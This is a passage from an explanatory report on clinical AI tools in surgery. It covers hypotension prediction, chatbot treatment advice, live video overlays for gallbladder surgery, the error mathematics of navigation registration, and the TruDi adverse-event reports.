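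The hypotension prediction index updates every 20 seconds. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) says that an alarm sounds at 85, and a pop-up suggesting action appears if the index stays that high for 40 seconds. Edwards Lifesciences' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* describes a second screen that helps the anaesthetist find the cause, so they can choose between measures such as fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

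Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found a problem in how the developers chose their training examples. Examples without hypotension came from the middle of 30-minute periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Examples with hypotension came from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was then. In these data, a pressure below 75 was therefore always followed by hypotension, so a program could get all of those examples right from the current pressure alone. In a real operation, however, a pressure of 72 often recovers. They suspected that the index had become little more than a converted blood pressure reading. Because the algorithm is secret, they used a simulation to support this.

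Davies, Sessler and colleagues replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (2024). The group included several employees and paid consultants of Edwards, which makes the index. They repeated the analysis with data from 2,022 patients, without selecting examples in this way. For predictions five minutes ahead, the index's AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.923, which they concluded was still highly useful. But the current blood pressure alone scored 0.932, and it also did slightly better than the index at 10 and 15 minutes. It accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The group defended the index's accuracy, but their results largely support the critics' main point, because the anaesthetist can already see the blood pressure on the monitor.

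Rellum and colleagues compared actual alarms in 91 patients. The index's pop-up, which appeared after a 40-second delay, was right 55.6% of the time. Simple alarms set at pressures between 70 and 75 mmHg sounded immediately and were right 20% to 32% of the time. When the researchers gave the simple alarms the same delay, the differences largely disappeared. The index's own immediate alarm was right 30.6% of the time. Most of the pop-up's advantage therefore seems to come from the delay, which any monitor could use.

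Randomised trials have found less hypotension with the index but no clear benefit to patients. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a pilot trial of 75 patients having major face, mouth or throat surgery, patients treated with the index typically had low blood pressure for 7 minutes, compared with 46 minutes under usual care. Clinicians also followed a treatment plan for the index group, so the prediction may not explain the whole difference. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues of 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group again had less hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in 6.7% of that group and 4.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

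A much larger trial had similar results. The HYT Group's *Hemodynamic management guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index* (2025) tested the index on patients having major abdominal surgery in 28 hospitals. NYSORA's *HPI*, a summary by an anaesthesia education organisation, reports no significant reduction in kidney injury. Complications occurred in 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the standard group, and both groups typically stayed in hospital for six days. The index group also received more drugs to raise blood pressure.

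An anaesthetist who sees a falling blood pressure and a high index may treat them as two independent warnings, even though the index mostly reflects the blood pressure. Before buying any prediction tool, a hospital should ask how much it improves on the simplest measure its staff already use.

### Chatbots as surgical advisers

Surgeons can also describe a case to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what to do. A chatbot accepts questions about almost any patient and usually answers with a recommendation and reasons instead of a probability.

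Researchers have mostly tested AI treatment recommendations by comparing chatbots with tumour boards, the groups of specialists who plan cancer treatment. In the largest colorectal study that Nikitaras and colleagues reviewed, three language models agreed with the board in 62.5% to 65.4% of 1,423 cases. The main analysis left out cases in which a model's answer changed when the researchers repeated the question. Some smaller studies found much higher agreement. In one study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% once the researchers told the model whether surgeons could remove the tumours. The model therefore did not have to make what is often the hardest judgement in such a case. Several of the studies used older models such as ChatGPT-4, and current ones may do better.

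Agreement with a tumour board is a flawed measure, because a model that improved on the board's decisions would score lower. In one study of 100 patients, however, the board's plan followed the German guideline in 94.1% of the cases in which it substantially disagreed with ChatGPT-4 before treatment, so ChatGPT-4's recommendation was probably not better in most of those cases.

The evidence behind an answer can also be weak. In a study of 20 cases that depended on tumour genetics, ChatGPT-4 suggested more treatments than the board and took less time, but its answers varied between runs. It also relied more often on weak evidence, including research not yet tested in patients. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* (Basile, Bolcato and colleagues, 2026), a legal review of AI in orthopaedics, also mentions invented content and outdated sources. A surgeon can discover an invented reference by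 trying to open it, but an outdated guideline is harder to notice because it is real and may support what the chatbot wrote.

General-purpose chatbots also usually lack authorisation to recommend surgery. The Danish model has a defined intended use in adults having planned surgery to cure colorectal cancer, at hospitals in the trial, with trained surgeons entering the data. A chatbot will answer a question about a child with a ruptured bowel even if nobody has tested it on such cases.

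Still, there is a good case for consulting them, because a language model alone did better than physicians working without it in both the 2024 diagnosis trial and the dermatology experiment described earlier. However, these tests used written questions, whereas on a ward someone first has to examine the patient and decide which facts are relevant. Nikitaras and colleagues also describe a study of live tumour boards for various cancers, in which AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced another 3.4%. The boards evidently found some of the advice useful, but this does not establish whether patients did better.

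A chatbot may be most useful for suggesting options that a surgeon would not have considered. Peter Nakaji, a neurosurgeon whom Peregrin interviewed, says there are three main approaches to one type of skull-base tumour, but surgeons often specialise in only one or two. A patient might never hear about the third. The safest way to use a chatbot is for the team to write down its own plan first, then ask the chatbot what the plan has missed and check any new suggestion against a current guideline or the original study.

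### What a standard for risk scores must fix

The software should show every input behind a score, with its date and source, and mark anything missing. The surgeon should be able to correct a fact and see the new risk immediately. In the first Danish tool, surgeons could not reopen a report and had to enter everything again. Surgeons in the simulations also wanted to know what was driving a patient's risk, so that they could treat it where possible. Showing this would help, but the display should warn that treating a factor may not remove the risk it adds to the prediction. If anaemia adds four percentage points, for example, curing it will not necessarily remove those four points, because the anaemia may be a sign of something else.

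The software should also block uses it wasn't intended for, since a warning in the manual is easy to miss. A model for planned surgery should give no result for an emergency and should reject blood tests that are too old. The AIDPRO-CRC trial sets the limit at 30 days. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limits for surgery, so the hospital would have to decide which questions staff may use it for.

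Every threshold needs a written justification that names the action it triggers and compares the harm of acting needlessly with the harm of missing a patient who needed the action. The justification should give the positive predictive value and the share of events missed, using the hospital's own complication rate. The hospital must keep checking these figures because drift can make a well-chosen threshold unsuitable.

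Surgeons need to be able to disagree with a recommendation without penalty, as surgeons in the Danish simulations repeatedly said. Basile and colleagues expect that surgeons will need stronger justification for departing from recommendations as these become better validated. Agreeing could then be safer for the surgeon even when it is worse for the patient. The record should therefore require a one-sentence reason whether the surgeon accepts or overrules a recommendation, so that both take the same effort. Managers should use these reasons to find faults in the model and should not rank surgeons by how often they overrule it.

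No hospital should refuse a patient surgery because of a score alone. Some of the Danish clinicians feared that this would happen to high-risk patients, even though the developers had excluded that use. A model that predicts death after surgery does not estimate what will happen without the operation. If a team decides not to operate, a named surgeon should record the expected outcome both with and without surgery, along with what the patient wants. For the woman with the bleeding tumour, a risk above 15% was a reason to prepare her carefully, but leaving the tumour in place might have been more dangerous than operating.

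## AI guidance on live surgical video

A surgeon may have only seconds to question an AI overlay on live video, whereas a surgical team can take days to question a risk score. Developers still have a good reason to build overlays, because most bile duct injuries start with a visual error. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues describe an analysis of 252 such injuries that attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion. Software that labels the cystic duct could prevent some of these injuries, but only if the surgeon has time to react and can tell when the label is wrong.

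### From camera frame to overlay

The camera in the patient's abdomen produces a rapid series of still pictures, or frames. The software passes each frame through a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. The network scores every pixel for each possible label, such as "cystic duct", "liver" or "background", and the software normally gives each pixel the label with the highest score.

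Surgeons prepare training examples by outlining structures on recorded frames. A training program then repeatedly compares the network's labels with these outlines and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Because outlining takes so much expert time, some developers first train the network on unlabelled video, which teaches it general patterns of shape and texture. *Where More Labels Stop Helping* (Maier, 2026) describes a network that Stilz and colleagues trained this way on over 30 million frames from 132 types of procedure.

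Labels generated frame by frame tend to flicker, so many programs smooth them over time. Suppose the software analyses ten frames a second and labels the cystic duct wrongly in 10% of them. If it displays the majority label from the last five frames, and the errors are independent, the display will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But real errors come in runs, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same. Blood that covers the duct in one frame probably covers it in all five, so the majority label will be wrong too. Smoothing also adds a delay, about 0.3 seconds in this example, because three of the last five frames must show a new label before the display changes.

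Finally, the software draws its colours over the picture. If the picture moves at 20 millimetres a second and the overlay is 0.2 seconds late, the colours are 4 millimetres out of place, which could be enough to mark the wrong duct. Delaying the picture to match would fix the alignment, but the surgeon would then see their own instruments move late.

### Phases, anatomy, zones and the critical view

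Phase recognition identifies the current step of the operation, such as freeing the gallbladder or clipping the duct. In principle it could trigger a safety prompt at the right moment, but its timing may be too imprecise. Cosma and colleagues describe EndoDigest, a program that searched recorded operations for the moment the surgeon cut the cystic duct. It was off by an average of 63 seconds in one set of 100 videos and 124 seconds in a later test at four hospitals. That is accurate enough to find a clip for later review, but a safety prompt that arrived a minute after the cut would be too late.

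Anatomy recognition software marks individual structures, and the small ones are hard for both people and software to identify. One program's outlines of the cystic duct and artery had an intersection over union (the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) of 65% with the reference outlines. Human annotators reached 70% with each other. The program therefore agreed with the reference outlines nearly as well as the people who trained it agreed with each other, though neither figure shows which outlines were correct.

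GoNoGoNet, developed by a group at University Health Network in Toronto, marks areas instead of naming structures. Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, describe its output as safe "Go" zones and dangerous "No-Go" zones for dissection. Go zones appear in green and No-Go zones in red, according to UHN Foundation's *UHNITED to transform surgery using AI*. A zone is easier to act on than a label but harder to check, because it gives the surgeon no particular fact to verify. If the software labels a structure "cystic duct", the surgeon can trace it to the gallbladder to see whether the label is right.

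Software that assesses the critical view of safety usually scores its three criteria separately. One program, DeepCVS, had a balanced accuracy of 71.4% across the criteria, where guessing would score 50%.

### How difficult operations break the chain

Heated instruments produce smoke, which blurs the edges that the network relies on. Its scores for different labels move closer together, and it may relabel a duct as "background". Smoothing across video frames can keep the old label on the screen for a moment after the surgeon has moved the duct, so the colour marks the wrong tissue. The surgeon can at least see the smoke and wait for it to clear.

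Blood lasts longer, covers the edges and gives everything a similar colour, which can confuse anatomy labels, zones and the critical view at the same time. One group tried having a second network redraw each bleeding frame as if there were no blood. Labels on the redrawn frames were significantly better, but the test used only 99 images from 20 patients. A redrawn frame also contains a guess about what lies under the blood, and the surgeon cannot check that guess until someone clears the blood.

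Scar tissue from inflammation can bind the duct, artery and gallbladder together so that surgeons disagree about where each one ends, and this uncertainty carries over to a network trained on their outlines. Phase recognition may also fail if the surgeon departs from the usual order of steps. A program that highlighted scar tissue, developed from 21 operations for acute inflammation, had a Dice coefficient of 0.61. Many other developers left out difficult operations. For example, the first program to detect landmarks in gallbladder surgery used training data that excluded bleeding and pronounced scarring.

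Errors caused by unusual anatomy are the hardest to spot, because the picture may be perfectly clear. A network can only assign the labels it has. If a duct from the right side of the liver joins the cystic duct, the network may label it "cystic duct" or "cystic artery" with high confidence. A program checking the critical view could then count two structures where there are three. Every frame would have the same wrong label, so smoothing across frames would make it look steady and trustworthy.

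### Accuracy on recorded video

Most of the evidence comes from recorded operations. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 studies in detail, and 24 of them went no further than an offline demonstration or an internal test. Eight tested a program on later cases or at other hospitals, six used one in the operating room, and one followed a system after hospitals had started using it.

Internal tests can badly overstate a program's accuracy. One program scored an intersection over union of 0.96, but its developers had split individual frames at random between training and testing. Frames from the same operation could therefore appear in both sets, and some test images may have been almost identical to training images. The program missed substantial parts of the anatomy on the developers' own unlabelled images.

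In a proper external test, GoNoGoNet recognised dangerous areas better than safe ones. Its F1 score (equivalent to the Dice coefficient when comparing areas) fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for No-Go zones and from 0.70 to 0.58 for Go zones. It found only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. This figure and the Go-zone F1 score together imply that roughly a third of the area it marked as safe lay outside the experts' safe zone, although the exact share depends on how the researchers averaged the frames. The reported accuracy of 92% doesn't reflect these errors well, because most of each picture is background.

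An uneven mix of cases can also inflate accuracy. In operations with a fluorescent dye that makes bile ducts glow, one program detected the main bile duct in 465 of the 468 short clips that showed it, but also wrongly reported it in 25 of the 31 that did not. Its overall accuracy was still 94.4% because nearly all the clips showed the duct. In some hospitals, surgeons rarely achieve the critical view in full. They had done so in only 4.33% of the 431 videos that researchers assessed with a program called SurgSmart, so a program that always answered "not achieved" would have been right about 96% of the time.

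Researchers are also testing general-purpose models that can describe a video in words. *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) reports on a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with 376,602 samples, which includes surgical phases and the critical view. Spoken commentary from such a model could be a useful safety check because it would not cover any of the picture. But fluent descriptions can be wrong about critical steps, as the AI-drafted operative reports were about clipping and cutting. Surgeons would also take longer to listen to a sentence than to notice a colour on the screen.

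### First uses in the operating room

The first operating-room studies mainly tested whether the equipment worked. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) ran several programs at once during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg in November 2021. The programs recognised phases, instruments, anatomy and the critical view at about 60 frames a second, without a malfunction. They worked from a second copy of the video, and the surgeons never saw the results. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study does not show how surgeons respond to overlays.

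In later studies, Japanese researchers displayed anatomical landmarks to surgeons during 10 operations and then another 20. Another group compared a program's live assessment of the critical view with the surgeon's own report in 40 planned operations. The two assessments matched in 33 of the 34 operations in which the surgeon reported achieving the view and in all six in which the surgeon did not. With only six negative cases, the program's true specificity could be as low as about 61%. Dayan and colleagues also found that surgeons' own reports are a weak standard.

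Hameed, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *What is the educational value and clinical utility of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 20 surgeons and trainees in Toronto about GoNoGoNet, which about half of them had used during surgery. Most considered it useful for training, but only 40% thought it improved decisions during an operation. Significant lag bothered 20%, and 30% said the tool disrupted the workflow, which probably means two and three of the ten people who used it live.

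### Effects on surgeons and patients

Overlays can improve surgeons' choices on video. In a small randomised experiment that Cosma and colleagues describe, a program that marked dangerous areas raised the share of safe incisions from 58% to 90%. In another experiment, anatomy overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of the changes to be safer. The other 30%, about 8% of all answers, brought no clear gain in safety, and some may have been harmful. Surgeons who tend to follow overlays will do better when the overlay is right and worse when it is wrong, so these results are compatible with the Morais experiment, in which surgeons accepted most of the wrong overlays.

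The evidence from real operations is weaker. After three hospitals introduced SurgSmart, scores for the quality of the critical view improved for 15 of 18 surgeons. The study had no comparison group, so the surgeons might have improved because they knew someone was scoring their videos. In a randomised study, also with 18 surgeons, AI-supported coaching helped surgeons achieve the view more often. Coaching avoids the time pressure of an overlay, because the surgeon and coach can replay the video.

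The Toronto group is now testing overlays during surgery. University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, the registration of a randomised trial, describes 10 surgeons or fellows who will each perform five operations, with or without two AI models. Expert surgeons who do not know which group a video belongs to will judge whether the surgeon achieved the critical view. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, another registry listing, gives June 2026 as the planned completion date for the main measurements.

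This is the right kind of trial, but it is very small. With 25 operations in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as an increase from 50% to 85% in the share of operations that achieve the critical view. Even that assumes the operations are independent, but one careful surgeon would account for five of them. The trial also can't show whether overlays prevent injuries. If the injury rate is 0.3%, only about one in seven trials of this size would include an injured patient.

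### Why bile duct injuries need very large trials

Cosma and colleagues put the rate of major bile duct injury at roughly 0.15% to 0.36%. Suppose it is 0.3% without AI and an overlay halves it to 0.15%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive. The result is about 15,700 patients per group, or 31,000 in total. The trial would expect 47 injuries in one group and about 24 in the other.

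A lower injury rate would require an even larger trial. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) reports 20 injuries among 32,740 hospital inpatients, or about 0.06%. Detecting a halving of that rate would take more than 150,000 patients. The count included only injuries recognised before discharge, so the true rate was probably higher. In the same data, robotic surgery had about a third as many injuries per operation as ordinary keyhole surgery, but the newsletter describes this finding as exploratory.

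Such a trial would need many hospitals, ideally with whole hospitals or surgeons randomised so that no surgeon has to alternate between operating with and without the overlay. Randomising this way would require even more patients, because results within one hospital resemble each other. Until such a trial is done, researchers will have to rely on substitute outcomes such as achieving the critical view of safety, which an overlay could improve without preventing any injuries. Cosma and colleagues, who searched up to August 2026, found no study in which AI reduced bile duct injuries, although UHN Foundation credits its colour-coded system with "significantly reducing the chance of error".

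### The time budget

For a warning to work, the surgeon must be able to stop before doing something irreversible:

system delay + noticing + judging + stopping < time remaining

Suppose the software takes 0.2 seconds to display a warning. The surgeon then needs 1 second to notice it, 2 seconds to judge whether it is right and 0.5 seconds to stop moving the scissors. The whole sequence takes 3.7 seconds. If it starts 2 seconds before the cut, the surgeon will stop 1.7 seconds too late.

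A faster computer wouldn't solve this, since the surgeon's part alone takes 3.5 seconds. Smoothing over five frames, as in the earlier example, would bring the total to 4 seconds. Published speeds are also easy to misread. Two programs in the review by Cosma and colleagues needed 0.06 and 0.18 seconds to process an image, but the full delay also includes the camera, cables and display. Frame rate doesn't measure delay either, since a program that handles 60 frames a second can still show each frame half a second late.

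Stopping at every warning without judging it would take the surgeon 1.7 seconds, which meets the 2-second deadline. This is reasonable if false alarms are rare, because a brief stop does little harm. If false alarms are common, the surgeon will start judging each warning again or ignore all the warnings.

A planned pause before clipping is a better way to create time. The surgeon stops with the duct and artery in view and does nothing irreversible until ready to continue. Thirty seconds would be more than enough to look at the overlay, pull the gallbladder aside for another view and ask a colleague. *Safety culture in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review by Visconti-Lopez, lists a formal pause before cutting among the main ways to prevent bile duct injury, though several of its recommendations rest on expert consensus. Surgeons can pause without AI, so a trial should compare a pause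 with an overlay against a pause alone, to avoid crediting the software with any benefit of the pause itself.

IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a French trial of a reminder during surgery. The trial has 40 planned patients and is due to end in May 2026. It excludes emergencies, where inflammation is more common and a reminder might matter most.

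A pause before clipping cannot prevent every injury, because a surgeon may burn or tear the bile duct earlier, while clearing the tissue around it. Continuous warnings could help prevent these earlier injuries, but only if they appear while the instrument is still well away from the duct.

### What to show and when

Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed surgeons, trainees, nurses and biomedical engineers to find out what operating-room staff want from these systems, and held two focus groups with patients (*The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*). The paper's abstract reports 22 interviews and 8 patients, but its results section reports 20 and 6. All the participants discussed GoNoGoNet. Amin Madani, one of the researchers, led that system's development. The interviews record preferences and worries, but do not measure how well people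 perform with each display.

The surgeons disagreed about when the overlay should be visible. Some wanted it on continuously, some wanted to switch it on and off, and others wanted it only near dangerous areas. One described a warning during a routine case as "a slow-down moment", while others worried about distraction. Another suggestion was to show the overlay to a trainee while the supervising surgeon watched the ordinary video. This has a safety advantage because the supervising surgeon judges the anatomy without the AI.

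Every respondent in the Toronto survey wanted to be able to turn the system on and off. That control is essential, but it shouldn't alone determine when surgeons consult the AI. A surgeon who has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct feels no doubt, and so has no reason to turn on the overlay. It is probably best to keep the overlay off for most of the dissection and show it at the planned pause in every operation, after the surgeon has pointed to the duct and artery and named them. If the overlay then doesn't match what the surgeon said, the team will know, and the surgeon will find it harder to reinterpret the display to fit the original plan.

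One surgeon in the interviews wanted to see the overlay only when the software was at least 90% confident, while others wanted a yellow zone for uncertain areas. Hiding uncertain labels makes the picture cleaner, but an uncoloured area could then mean either that the software found no danger or that it could not tell. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A yellow zone, or a plain message that the software cannot read the picture, would be safer.

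The overlay should colour only anatomy visible on camera. Software can draw the likely course of a visible duct under fat or scar tissue, but the surgeon could not tell a good guess from a bad one. An overlay built from a scan might show hidden ducts if the software aligns the scan correctly with the patient. Inferred anatomy of either kind should look clearly different from visible anatomy.

Green zones are harder to justify than red ones because a surgeon may cut a bile duct that the software wrongly marks green, whereas a safe area wrongly marked red only causes a short delay. One surgeon in the interviews feared being "falsely reassured", and a test of GoNoGoNet suggests that the fear is realistic. Researchers ran the software on videos of 11 operations with bile duct injuries and 11 without. In the operations with injuries, surgeons touched more tissue outside the Go zone, but some of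 the contacts that caused the injuries were inside it.

The surgeon also needs a way to hide the overlay in one step, such as a foot pedal. In the Toronto trial, surgeons have to ask a research coordinator to turn the models off. That is workable in a study, but too slow if the patient starts bleeding in an area the overlay covers. While the overlay is hidden, the screen should show that it is off, so that nobody mistakes the missing red zone for a sign that the tissue is safe.

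### What a standard for live guidance must fix

A standard should require the developer to name the decision that the overlay supports and the last moment at which it can still help. The developer must then measure the total time from the camera capturing an image to the surgeon's hand responding, using practising surgeons who do not know when a warning will come. The standard should also set a maximum delay rather than rely on an average, because software that usually takes 0.2 seconds may sometimes take 2, and the slow warnings may be the ones that matter. When the software exceeds that limit, the overlay should disappear and the screen should display the reason.

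The standard should require a pause before clipping and cutting in every operation, whether or not the AI is working. Phase recognition is too unreliable to trigger the pause, but the nurse who hands over the clip applier could start it, because the surgeon can't clip the duct without that tool. During the pause, the surgeon should confirm the three criteria of the critical view before turning on the AI overlay. If the surgeon and the AI disagree, or the surgeon can't achieve the view, the surgeon should look again, X-ray the bile ducts, call in a second surgeon or switch to a safer operation that leaves part of the gallbladder behind, and should never cut to settle the question.

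The display should not signal "safe to cut", whether with a green zone, a tick or a spoken phrase. A program that assesses the critical view should list the criteria it could not confirm rather than announce that the surgeon has achieved the view. The platform in Dayan and colleagues' study sometimes identified the view when it was absent, and during an operation that error could encourage the surgeon to go ahead.

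Developers should publish separate results for operations with smoke, bleeding, severe inflammation and unusual anatomy, using patients and hospitals not included in training. If there are too few of these difficult cases to give a useful result, the intended use should exclude them, and the surgeon should know this before operating. The system should also save the overlay as the surgeon saw it, including when it was late or hidden. If a surgeon cut the wrong duct, a recording of the plain video would not show whether they had ignored a warning, followed a wrong label or received the right label too late.

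## Surgical navigation and partly autonomous robots

An overlay made from live video can mark only what the camera sees, whereas surgical navigation uses a scan to show hidden structures, such as an artery behind a thin wall of bone. If the scan is badly aligned with the patient, the display shows these structures in the wrong place, and surgeons usually cannot see them to check. Some robots also cut along plans aligned in this way, so a bad alignment can make them cut in the wrong place.

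### From scan to instrument position

Navigation starts with a CT or MRI scan, from which software builds a 3D model of the patient's anatomy. In the operating room, registration aligns the model with the patient's body. The surgeon typically touches several markers with a tracked pointer, and the software finds the shift and rotation that best match these points to the markers' positions on the scan. *LARK* (2026) describes a low-cost tracking system that uses this kind of matching.

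Navigation systems use cameras or a magnetic field to track the instruments and a reference fixed to the patient, and a screen shows the instrument's tip on the patient's scan. Other systems use a headset to overlay the anatomy on the surgeon's view of the patient, as in *SurgNavAR* (2026).

AI can outline the anatomy, help with registration or plan a route. A mistake in registration or tracking makes the instrument appear in the wrong place, and a mistake in outlining can be just as dangerous because it misplaces the anatomy.

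### Marker error and target error

After registration, the software can report the fiducial registration error, or marker error, which is how closely the markers match in millimetres. The patient's safety depends on the target registration error, or target error, which is the distance between the surgical target's displayed and actual positions. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* explains that the target error can be measured directly only at known markers or anatomical landmarks. The marker error is therefore a common substitute, which *Do Public Datasets Assure Unbiased Comparisons for Registration Evaluation?* (2020) attributes to convenience.

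The marker error can be zero even when the target error is large. For example, if the patient's skin slides 3 millimetres between the scan and the operation, all the markers stuck to it move together. The software can still match the markers perfectly, but it will show everything under the skin 3 millimetres from its true position.

Small random errors in locating the markers also matter. They can tilt the model slightly, which hardly moves points near the markers but moves distant points a lot. *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, a radiotherapy study, gives the standard approximation, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues derived:

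target error² ≈ (L² ÷ N) × [1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

N is the number of markers and L is the typical error in locating one. The three numbered terms refer to three perpendicular axes through the centre of the marker set, where d is the target's distance from an axis and f is the markers' typical distance from it. The study also gives a formula for estimating L from the marker error: marker error² = L² × (N − 2) ÷ N. All errors are root-mean-square averages, so individual errors can be larger.

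Suppose a surgeon is working deep in a patient's sinuses, 90 millimetres directly behind the centre of four markers on the face. The markers form a flat square with 60-millimetre sides, and the marker error is 1 millimetre, so L² is 2. The target lies on the axis that points straight back and is 90 millimetres from each of the other two axes. The markers are 30 millimetres from each of those two axes. The bracket is therefore 1 + ⅓ × (9 + 9 + 0) = 7, and the target error is √(2 ÷ 4 × 7), or about 1.9 millimetres.

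If the markers formed a square with 30-millimetre sides, the term in brackets would be 25 and the target error would be about 3.5 millimetres, although the marker error would still be 1 millimetre.

| Marker layout | Marker error | Typical error 10 mm behind the markers | Typical error 90 mm behind the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mm square | 1.0 mm | 0.7 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 30 mm square | 1.0 mm | 0.8 mm | 3.5 mm |

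If the errors follow a normal distribution, the error at the target would exceed about 3 millimetres in one operation in 20 with the wider layout and about 6 millimetres with the narrower one. An error of either size could matter beside a major artery.

Staff can lower the marker error by removing a marker, yet make the alignment worse. If each marker is located as accurately as before, going from four markers to three lowers the expected marker error from 1.0 to 0.8 millimetres but raises the error at the centre of the markers from 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres. Removing a marker is sensible if it has clearly slipped, but not if the only aim is a lower marker error.

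### Touching a known landmark

Surgeons can test the alignment by touching the pointer to a landmark they can recognise both in the patient and on the scan. If the pointer rests on the surface of a bone but the display shows it 3 millimetres inside, the error at that spot is at least 3 millimetres. It could be more, because touching a flat surface does not reveal a sideways shift. A corner or a narrow ridge makes a better landmark.

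The landmark should not be one of the points used for registration, since the software has already adjusted the model to fit those points. *SurgNavAR* used a 3D-printed head with ten small pits and measured the target error at pits left out of the registration. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a spinal navigation study, used five points for registration and three others for the test.

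The landmark should also be near the target. In the sinus example, a check 10 millimetres behind the markers would typically show an error of 0.7 or 0.8 millimetres, so the surgeon could not tell the good layout from the bad one. Surgeons need to repeat the test during the operation, because the marker error is calculated at registration and will not change if someone later knocks the reference.

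A surgeon cannot tell whether soft tissue has moved by touching bone. *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated* (2019) noted that the brain changes shape during surgery, yet standard practice was still to align the scan as if the brain were rigid. Software that bends the model to follow the tissue makes errors that are less predictable and harder to check. The problem would be worse for the woman with gallstones, because the surgeon pulls the gallbladder and its ducts out of their usual position to see them.

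### The TruDi sinus navigation case

In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the TruDi Navigation System for sinus surgery. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. A Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined what happened after the software was added.

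In the roughly three years TruDi had been on the market before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one case, the fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked, and in another, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

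Two patients each had a stroke after an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Both have filed lawsuits in Texas alleging that TruDi's AI contributed. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is correct, the surgeon could not have caught the error. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence about the device than two cases from different surgeons.

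Acclarent has denied the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any alleged injuries. It added that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and both cases were still in progress in February 2026.

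The reports are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show whether the AI caused harm. They rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published the number of operations, so the change in the rate of reports is unknown. To take invented figures, if surgeons used TruDi in 10,000 operations in total before the change and 100,000 afterwards, the rate barely changed, from 8 to 10 reports per 10,000 operations. If they used it in only 20,000 operations afterwards, the rate rose to 50 per 10,000.

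Even if the number of operations were known, the reports would be hard to interpret. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and some incidents go unreported. Surgeons might have used the newer version on harder cases, or reported problems more readily once they knew it contained AI. Reports often contain little information about the cause. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

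Integra's reply has the same weakness as the lawsuits. The lack of evidence for a causal link means little if nobody has collected the data needed to detect one.

Logs from every operation could settle much of the dispute. They would need to record the software version, the AI features in use, the marker error, every landmark check, and the displayed position of the instrument alongside the camera video. Investigators could then compare injury rates in similar patients with and without the AI. They could also find out what went wrong in a single case. If the landmark check was accurate at the start but 5 millimetres off an hour later, the reference had probably moved. If the instrument's position was right but the outline of the artery was wrong, the AI model or the scan was at fault.

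### TESSA and scan-based overlays

In July 2026, the FDA authorised Smith+Nephew's TESSA system for arthroscopy (keyhole surgery inside a joint) through the De Novo pathway, which is for devices with no close equivalent on the market. According to *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026), cloud-based AI turns the patient's MRI or CT scan into a 3D model, which the system overlays on live video during the operation.

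The overlay combines three sources of error. The AI can outline a structure wrongly, the system can misalign the model, and the overlay can lag behind the camera. But the surgeon can see the real and virtual bone in the same picture, so a bad alignment may be obvious where their edges do not match. A separate navigation screen does not allow this comparison.

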